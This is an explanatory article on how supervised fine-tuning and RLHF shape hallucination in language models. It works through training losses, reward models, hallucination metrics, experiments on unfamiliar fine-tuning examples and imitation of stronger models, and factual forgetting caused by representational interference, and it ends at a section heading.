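# How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF cause hallucination, and how each stage can be changed to reduce it

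## How chat models are trained and how hallucination is measured

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given some text. It produces sentences by picking a next word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they sometimes state something false as fluently and confidently as something true. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. Both the text from which a model first learns and the later training that turns it into an assistant contribute to the problem. This later training has two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to produce answers that people, or a second model that predicts people's judgements, rate highly. Either stage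 can increase or reduce hallucination, depending on the answers and ratings used.

### From next-word prediction to a chat model

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hallucination, describes a model that was asked who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answered "Queen Urraca of Castile", but the right answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. This question is a convenient example to follow through training.

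In pre-training, the first stage, developers split a huge body of web text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, training raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this is the same as learning to predict whole documents, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. The resulting base model imitates text in general. If several pages in the corpus name the mother of Afonso II, the model may well complete "The mother of Afonso II was" correctly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy.

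Lambert also gives one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", to two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, began with George W. Bush and went on to an executive order, the governor of Florida and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model's output already contained the fact. This illustrates what Lambert calls the elicitation view of post-training, that the later stages mostly draw out what is already in the base model. He thinks this view applies only to lighter recipes, since the newest ones use far more computation after pre-training.

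In SFT, developers collect prompts and obtain a written answer, the target, for each. They then minimise

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1 \dots y_T$ are the tokens of the target, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token after everything that precedes it. This is the pre-training loss, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01. If the target names Dulce Berenguer and the base model gave her name almost no probability, the strongest corrections in the answer fall on her name. No term in the formula depends on whether the target is true or whether the base model could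 have produced the fact, so a target that named Urraca would train the model in the same way.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. For the same stage, Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them from other models.

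Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare, across 33,000 prompts. For the Afonso question, a labeller might rank answers that say "Dulce", "Urraca" and "I don't know". Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The team put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

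These pairs train a reward model. The developers take the fine-tuned model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is

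$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance for each; a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and certainly does not measure truth. The fit is also loose. The reward models in the InstructGPT work predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which people agreed with each other, so much of the shortfall may be disagreement among the judges.

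Then comes reinforcement learning. There are no targets now. The model writes its own answer, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the chat model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the chat model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

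This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after SFT the model answers "Urraca" 50% of the time, "Dulce" 30% and "I don't know" 20%. Dulce is correct, but the labellers could not tell the two names apart and disliked non-answers, so both names score 1 and the abstention scores 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier for a name is $e^2$, about 7.4, and the new shares are roughly 60% Urraca, 36% Dulce and 3% "I don't know". The false answer has become more common although the reward model never ranked it above the true one. If a fact-checker instead gives Dulce 1 and the other answers 0, the shares become 76% Dulce, 17% Urraca and 7% abstention. Real training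 only approximates this optimum, but it is still true that a smaller $\beta$ produces a stronger shift towards answers with higher rewards, and that an answer the reference model almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very large.

Four abbreviations name variations on this scheme.

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, restrains how far any single update can move the model.
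- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to one prompt and credits each by how far its score lies above the group's average.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) does away with the separate reward model: Rafailov and colleagues solve the optimum above for $r$ and insert it into the Bradley–Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels, so that training on the pairs directly raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
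- RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) takes the score from an automatic check of correctness, for instance of the final answer to a mathematics problem.

Current recipes use many such steps in sequence. Tülu 3 follows SFT with training on about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models and combine their skills in one model. The leading companies do not publish full details, so outside researchers study the separate stages on open models.

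### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that the model has no basis for. This definition includes lucky guesses and claims that nobody can check. Zhang and colleagues also count all unverifiable content as hallucination, but acknowledge that others would not. In practice, lucky guesses usually are not counted, because a test that compares answers with a key marks them as correct.

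The word "hallucination" covers two different failures. One is a false claim about the world, like the one about Urraca. The other is unfaithfulness to a text that the user has supplied. In another example from the same survey, a user asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill, and the summary calls him Lucas. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the terms factuality and faithfulness for the two. An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, is more confusing because papers define "extrinsic" differently. For Alansari and Luqman, an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, and the addition may be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, which a true addition could hardly do.

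This affects how to read published results. The InstructGPT paper reports a hallucination rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. Those figures come from tasks such as summarisation, where labellers checked for information that was not in the input, so they don't measure errors on questions like the Afonso one. The paper tested claims about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and reports gains that it calls small but significant. Most of the recent research, and most of the evidence on how post-training causes hallucination, concerns claims about the world.

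Answering "I don't know" is an abstention, not a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues class it as a separate fault, under-informativeness, but it is a fault only when the model would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention. If the model would have been wrong, abstaining prevents a false statement.

### How researchers measure it

On short questions with one right answer, each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct answer, the error rate is the share with a wrong one, and the abstention rate is the rest. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, lends itself to this three-way count. Many papers also give accuracy on attempted questions only, which leaves abstentions out of the denominator. Two invented models, each facing the same 100 questions, show how much the choice matters:

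| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Error rate, all questions | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy, attempted questions | 50% | 80% |

Model B makes a fifth as many false statements as Model A but has lower plain accuracy. If B is a retrained version of A, the retraining also removed at least ten correct answers. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses points, B scores higher than A once the deduction exceeds a quarter of a point. Most benchmarks deduct nothing, which Kalai and colleagues argue rewards guessing. Scoring only attempted questions instead rewards declining to answer, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. An error rate should therefore be reported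 with coverage, meaning how much correct information the model still gives.

Long answers often mix true and false claims, which a single verdict per answer can't show. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) breaks an answer into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, averaged over the prompts the model answers. It measures factual precision and has the same weakness as accuracy on attempted questions. A biography with five safe claims, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores only 80%. *FActScore* warns that a model may score higher by abstaining too often or writing less.

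*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, states that the method assumes that support for a claim is never debatable, that every claim has equal weight, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Equal weight is the hardest assumption to accept, because it means a wrong cause of death counts no more than a wrong middle name. VeriScore, which came after FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims and looks for support in web search results, so it suits answers that mix facts with advice or opinion.

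A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. To measure a language model's calibration, researchers take the probability it assigns to each answer or ask it to state a percentage. They then group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. A calibrated model can still give poor answers. A forecaster who always predicts the yearly average chance of rain is calibrated, and so is Model A if it says it is "50% sure" of every answer. But calibration lets a user or developer choose a sensible confidence level below which the model should decline to answer.

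### Errors before any post-training

Base models hallucinate too, and Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated ones must. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model can learn only if it appears in the training data. The monofact rate is the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It is a good estimate of the share of probability that belongs to facts that don't appear there at all (the Good–Turing estimate). A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, such as the 364 wrong birthdays for each person. Nearly all of that probability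 therefore goes to false statements, and the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are normally tiny. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free data and no prompts, though Kalai and colleagues later extended it to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times. A miscalibrated model can also hallucinate less than the monofact rate, and post-training can cause miscalibration.

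Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on very simple models that predict each item only from the previous one, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As they raised the monofact rate from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the monofact rate here because miscalibration also rose. They also fine-tuned transformers, the architecture of modern language models, on invented biographical text. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those examples, cut hallucination by up to 40%. The coefficients varied a good deal with the model and the data, so the experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size.

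Models also make errors because the pre-training text contains false and outdated statements, or because they misuse facts they have learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models could tell apart pairs of similar scientists. Each description included a fact that ruled out one of the pair. When the only answer options were the two names, error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. Because the study tested finished chat models, it cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

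## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know or that are wrong

During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce each target whether or not the base model had learned the fact in it. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley that training on facts the base model has not learned teaches it to make things up. Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, made the same argument at greater length that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

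### The behaviour-cloning argument

In a talk reported by The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman described a pre-trained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to read facts from the graph and turn them into answers. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model already has this fact, so the example teaches it to find the fact and state it. Now suppose the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, "Solo", did not appear in the pre-training data. The answer is correct, but the model has no fact to find, so it can learn to give a film title anyway. (The example is imperfect because anyone could guess this title from the question.) Schulman claims that behaviour cloning, which is learning by imitating demonstrations, works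 as intended only when the demonstrations stay within what the model knows.

Goldberg's argument applies only to questions that the model must answer from its parametric knowledge. If a user supplies a text and asks for a summary, the model can take its facts from the text, and if the user asks for a story, nothing has to be true. When the model knows the answer to a question, SFT strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge. When it doesn't, Goldberg argues, the model may simply memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful, because developers want it to handle questions that are not in the data. Or it may generalize and learn to produce answers without any basis, which is what Goldberg means when he writes that "supervised training teaches the model to lie".

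The SFT loss pushes the model to guess when it doesn't know the target answer. In the earlier example of Afonso II's mother, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can't tell which of 50 queens she was. If it gives each name a probability of 2%, the target "Dulce" adds $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ to the loss. If it instead gives 90% to "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% evenly over the 50 names, the same target adds about 6.2. The loss is lower for guessing, even though a guess would be wrong 98% of the time.

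SFT can also teach a model to withhold facts it knows. This happens if the model knows that the answer is Dulce but the target is "I don't know". Goldberg expected it to happen to models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, because a GPT model abstains on some questions that the model being trained could have answered.

Annotators cannot easily avoid either error, because they don't know what the base model knows. Even an accurate answer can be a bad target, as with "Solo". Other targets are false because an annotator made a mistake or machine-written data contained an error. Developers also copy many targets from stronger models, and these may be false, or true but unknown to the model being trained.

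When a model can't answer a question, training it on a false answer teaches it nearly the same behaviour as training it on the true one. In the example above, "Urraca" and "Dulce" each add 3.9 to the loss, and training on either encourages guessing. If the model did know the right answer, training on a false one does more harm because it makes the right answer less probable. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that training on incorrect answers could cause a model to withhold information.

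### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this line of thought into a prediction that they could test. They call a fine-tuning example unfamiliar if it requires concepts beyond the base model's knowledge. It is hard for a model to learn the right answer to each such question, because its existing representations offer little help. But it can still reduce the loss by learning what targets for unfamiliar questions tend to look like. In SFT, the best prediction of this sort is

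$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{(x,\, y) \in U} -\log g(y)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, each with a question $x$ and a target $y$, and $g(y)$ is the predicted probability of that target. Kang and colleagues call $g$ a "blind guess" because it has to be the same for every question. The sum is smallest when $g$ matches the frequencies of the targets. If 60 of 100 unfamiliar examples have the target B and 40 have C, the best blind guess is 60% for B and 40% for C. The hypothesis is that models learn this distribution during fine-tuning and fall back on it for other unfamiliar questions.

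The most exact test used MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Kang and colleagues first gave the base model, Llama 2 7B, each question along with a few solved examples and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if that probability was below about 70% (a negative logarithm above 0.36). They then prepared two fine-tuning sets, each half familiar and half unfamiliar. In the first set, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in both halves. The second set had the same familiar half, but the targets in its unfamiliar half were 50% B and 50% C, and all other training details were the same.

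Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% B and 50% C, even on questions whose correct answer was A or D. The preference for B and C can only have come from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Because this preference did not appear on familiar questions, the second model must have picked up some internal signal of what it knew and switched between two ways of answering based on that signal.

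The second test used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and allowed the model to abstain. The base model answered each question 12 times, and Kang and colleagues classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six of the answers were wrong. They fine-tuned three models, which differed only in the targets:

| Targets for familiar questions | Targets for unfamiliar questions | Result as test questions became less familiar |
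|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Correct answer | "I don't know" | More and more abstentions |
| Correct answer or "I don't know", at random | Correct answer or "I don't know", at random | No change in how often the model abstained |

The model in the last row was trained on as many "I don't know" targets as the one above it, but its abstentions were unrelated to what it knew. Adding examples of abstention therefore isn't enough; they have to be paired with the questions the base model fails. The last row also shows the withholding error, since some of the random "I don't know" targets were assigned to familiar questions and the model then abstained on familiar questions at test time.

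Every target in the first row was true. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to questions it knew little about, but the base model would also have got most of them wrong, so this row alone doesn't show that fine-tuning increased hallucination. The evidence comes from comparing it with the second row. Both rows used the same questions and the same base model, and changing the targets of the unfamiliar examples determined whether the model made a false statement or abstained when it didn't know the answer.

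Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiment with another open model, Mistral 7B, and found the same pattern. They plot these results without quoting percentages, so the direction of each shift is clearer than its size. They acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar, and that they fine-tuned models for single tasks rather than general use. Both base models are small and date from 2023.

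In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2024, Kang and colleagues relate the result to an older finding about neural networks without pre-training. As inputs become less like the training data, the output of such a network drifts towards a constant that reflects the whole training set. In a fine-tuned language model, the output it falls back on for unfamiliar inputs reflects only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data, which may be a small part. Developers can therefore change the model's behaviour on everything it doesn't know by correcting a limited set of examples.

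A long target answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a target about Bridget Driscoll, the first recorded pedestrian killed by a car in Great Britain. One version gives her birthplace and home, and the other says only that she died in a motor accident. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on detailed targets wrongly says that Edith Wilson was Lyndon Johnson's wife and a former seamstress, while a model trained on sparse targets says only that she was a former first lady. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies the same reasoning to real instruction data, where detailed answers can contain claims that the base model never firmly learned.

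Accuracy depends on how well known the facts in the targets are, as well as on whether they are true. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghosal and others in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts tended to be more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones.

### What the argument assumes

Goldberg writes that his argument "provably holds", unlike two other arguments for reinforcement learning that he finds less convincing. But his post contains no proof, and its most important step is an assumption about generalization. A model that learns to answer "Solo" without knowing the fact could have learned to answer every question, to guess only on questions about films, or to give whatever sort of answer usually goes with unfamiliar questions. The training example fits all three rules. Kang and colleagues' results support the last one, at least within one set of questions. Only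 experiments can establish how far the behaviour spreads, say from film trivia to medical advice.

The argument also doesn't account for the false statements that base models already produce, as Kalai and Vempala's result implies. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might therefore preserve a tendency to guess without creating or strengthening it. One reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT data, the SFT model hallucinated less than the base model. Schulman and Goldberg's claim is easier to defend if they mean only that SFT on unknown facts rewards guessing instead of teaching the model to abstain.

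Goldberg concludes from this that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions the model has to answer from its own knowledge. He reasons that nobody can keep unknown facts out of the targets, because nobody knows what the model knows. But Kang and colleagues got a usable estimate of what the base model knew by asking it each question 12 times. They then changed the targets for the questions it failed and taught it to abstain with SFT alone. So Goldberg's conclusion doesn't follow for short questions, where this testing takes little compute and "I don't know" is a complete answer. His argument is stronger for long answers, because their targets would have to leave out the unknown claims and keep the rest.

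Schulman took the more moderate view that SFT could teach a model to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, but that reinforcement learning was needed to teach it when to do so. However, the second TriviaQA model learned something about when to abstain without reinforcement learning. Still, that experiment relied on a model's ability to estimate whether it knows the answer to a simple question, and Schulman accepted that models seem to have this ability.

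Goldberg did not think reinforcement learning would make abstention easy to teach. If a model never produces "I don't know", the scorer has no abstentions to reward, so he suggested starting with some SFT on examples of abstention. He also worried that either method could make a model abstain too often.

### Whether fine-tuning simply teaches the fact

Several readers of Goldberg's post questioned Schulman's premise that fine-tuning changes how the model reads its knowledge graph but not the graph itself. That might hold if training changed only a small part of the network, but if it updates all the weights, the "Solo" example may simply add the fact to the graph. The model would then be right to answer "Solo" the next time, having learned the fact in much the same way as it learned facts in pre-training.

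In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 questions that the base model consistently answered correctly and 8,000 that it never did. When they updated all the weights, the model learned to answer 94.6% of the unknown training questions correctly. When they updated only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, it answered 1.0% of the unknown questions correctly and still answered 94.6% of the known ones. The objection therefore holds for individual facts, provided that training changes the right weights.

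The training also has to go on for long enough. In the same experiments, the model learned the question-and-answer format during the first one or two passes through the data and only then began to learn the new facts. Stopping early can thus teach a model to answer in the required style before it has learned much of the content. In the later passes, learning new facts made the model lose some of the old ones. This order may help explain a 2024 result, cited by Kalai and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

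Teaching a model the name of one film doesn't teach it the name of another, and most of the questions that users ask are not in the fine-tuning data. For those questions, what matters is whether the model guesses or abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they don't measure this. They find that behaviour cloning explains the loss of old facts poorly, but that finding is little evidence about questions the model could never answer.

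Kang and colleagues did measure guessing on unfamiliar questions, but they trained their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The objection about updating all the weights therefore applies to their experiments too. A better test would be to update all the weights until the model has learned the unfamiliar targets, and then ask it new unfamiliar questions. Once the model has memorized a target, further training on that example does little to encourage blind guessing. But the earlier passes may already have taught the model to guess, and further training might not remove the habit.

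A base model that has learned an enormous number of facts in pre-training still invents birthdays and book dates when asked for ones it has not learned. So the comparison with pre-training is also less reassuring than the readers supposed when one of them wrote that pre-training does not teach models to lie.

### Copying a stronger model

Schulman applied his argument to Alpaca, a then-popular recipe for fine-tuning a small open model on the outputs of a more capable OpenAI model. He predicted that the small model would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often, because many of the answers it copied would contain facts it did not know. Goldberg made a similar prediction, because the two models probably know different facts.

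Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much such copies gain from ChatGPT's outputs. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They also made a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about subjects on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned several models, including two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, for a single pass through the data. Accuracy on Natural Questions was as follows:

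| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The broad data made both models less accurate, but crowd workers who compared the answers didn't notice, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, judging style, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's outputs and 98–99% of the fine-tuned models' outputs. In one example, an imitation model's answer about two reinforcement learning algorithms has an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just like ChatGPT's, but Gudibande and colleagues judge its content completely inaccurate.

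These results fit Schulman's prediction but do not confirm it. Gudibande and colleagues did not test which of ChatGPT's answers the base models already knew, and they did not separate wrong answers from abstentions. They attribute the fall in accuracy to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmark. The benchmark also required an exact match with a short reference answer, so a wordier model could lose points without knowing less. The rise in authoritative tone is stronger evidence of a problem, because the models learned to sound more confident while their measured accuracy did not improve.

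In the last row of the table, accuracy rose by five to seven points, even though the targets also came from a stronger model and some of them presumably contained facts that LLaMA didn't know. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the argument. The examples probably taught the models to give short factual answers, which let them use more of what they had learned in pre-training. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models also guessed more when they didn't know the answer, so the table doesn't rule out an increase in false statements.

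The same row offers a little indirect evidence about false targets. ChatGPT got most of the benchmark's questions wrong, at least by the exact-match standard, so its 6,000 answers probably included a fair number of errors, even if it chose easier questions when writing its own. The models still improved, so accuracy can evidently rise despite some false targets. The experiment doesn't show how many false targets a model can tolerate or how they affect its confidence. Neither Gudibande and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues varied whether the targets were true. Measuring the damage from annotators' mistakes would require training on the same questions with true and with false answers, separately for facts the base model knows and facts it doesn't.

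Gudibande and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep new knowledge out of fine-tuning, and so avoid imitating better models. They cite Schulman, Goldberg and Leo Gao's 2021 post *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. This advice did not become standard practice; Tülu 3's SFT data, for example, are largely machine-written. The advice is also broader than the paper's evidence supports, because its most accurate LLaMA models on Natural Questions also imitated a better model.

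## How learning new facts damages facts the model already had

If SFT goes on long enough, a model can learn facts that the base model lacked, but it then starts to get some of its old facts wrong. For example, a model that used to place Milan in Italy may place it in Greece after learning where a few thousand new towns are. Researchers call this factual forgetting. Studies of it use "hallucination" only for these losses, so they don't count an invented birthday for a person the base model had never learned about.

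### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

To measure forgetting, researchers first have to find out what the base model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a test for this called SLiCK. It puts each question to the base model many times, each time after a different handful of solved examples, because the choice of examples can change the answer. It then gives the fact one of four grades:

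- Highly known: the model's most probable answer is right every time.
- Maybe known: the most probable answer is right after some sets of examples and wrong after others.
- Weakly known: the most probable answer is always wrong, but the right one sometimes turns up when answers are drawn at random from the model's probabilities.
- Unknown: the right answer never turns up.

The grades describe what one particular model knows. Kaplan and colleagues applied the test to Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 20 sets of examples per question. Of 3,530 questions about capitals, the countries where places are located, and the languages and origins of artworks, 47% were highly known, 32% maybe known, 5% weakly known and 16% unknown.

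Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested the models on other questions without giving them any source text. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what they already knew. The unknown examples did little harm until the models learned them, after which accuracy on old facts fell roughly in proportion to the number learned.

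This delay makes early stopping useful. Developers track accuracy on a separate set of questions during training and stop when it peaks. By then, the model has learned the task and the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping there avoids much of the damage. Filtering the unknown examples out of the data removes the cause, so the stopping point matters less. With either method, the model doesn't learn most of the new facts.

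Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts, and tested the model on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the training data, fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When they fine-tuned on only the highly known facts, in the same format, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop.

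The damage was greater for maybe-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues also report approximate accuracy on test facts of the other grades:

| Grade of test fact | Before fine-tuning | After SFT on known and unknown facts | After SFT on highly known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| Maybe known | 64% | 43% | 60% |
| Weakly known | 15–17% | 14% | 4–5% |

Maybe-known facts, about a third of the total, lost 21 points. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, lost 18 to 19 points on them and 11 to 12 on highly known facts. As the last row shows, when Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on facts it knew very well, it lost most of its ability to recall weakly known ones. They suggest that such training reinforces a way of retrieving facts that works only for firmly stored ones. Few facts are weakly known, but a filter that keeps only the easiest examples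 evidently does some harm.

### Three explanations and a test

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. The first, proposed by Schulman, is behaviour cloning, in which a model that learns to answer some questions without a basis starts to do the same with others. They cite Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), *How do language models learn facts?*, for the claim that a model's responses shift during training towards answers with no basis in its prior knowledge. The second is limited capacity. A model of a given size can store only so many facts, so new ones replace old ones when it is nearly full. The third is interference, in which learning about one thing changes how the model answers questions about things it represents similarly.

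To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the locations of invented places, each assigned to a random real country. One set of places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other set had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Every question was about which country a place is in, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in every case.

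After the model learned a million facts about the name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points. With the random identifiers, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points at every dataset size, including a million facts. Limited capacity can't explain this difference, because the model learned the same number of facts in both cases.

The form of the answers made little difference. In another comparison with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. Name-like places caused losses of 38 to 41 points with either type of answer, while random identifiers caused losses of about 4 points.

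They also tested intermediate degrees of similarity, by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with fragments of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the base model's internal representations of these places were to its representations of real cities. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

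| Invented places | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Loss on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. This is better evidence for interference than a comparison of the two extremes alone, because the extremes differ in many ways besides similarity. For example, "Loc_fcfb46ee" does not look like the name of a town.

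In a third measurement, Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the model's representations of known places moved from their original positions during training, using one minus the cosine similarity. In every model they compared, the representations shifted by about 5% in the first pass, as the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at about 5% in models trained on random identifiers but grew to about 11% in those trained on name-like places. Learning about invented places such as Bergadena therefore altered the model's representations of real ones.

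### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

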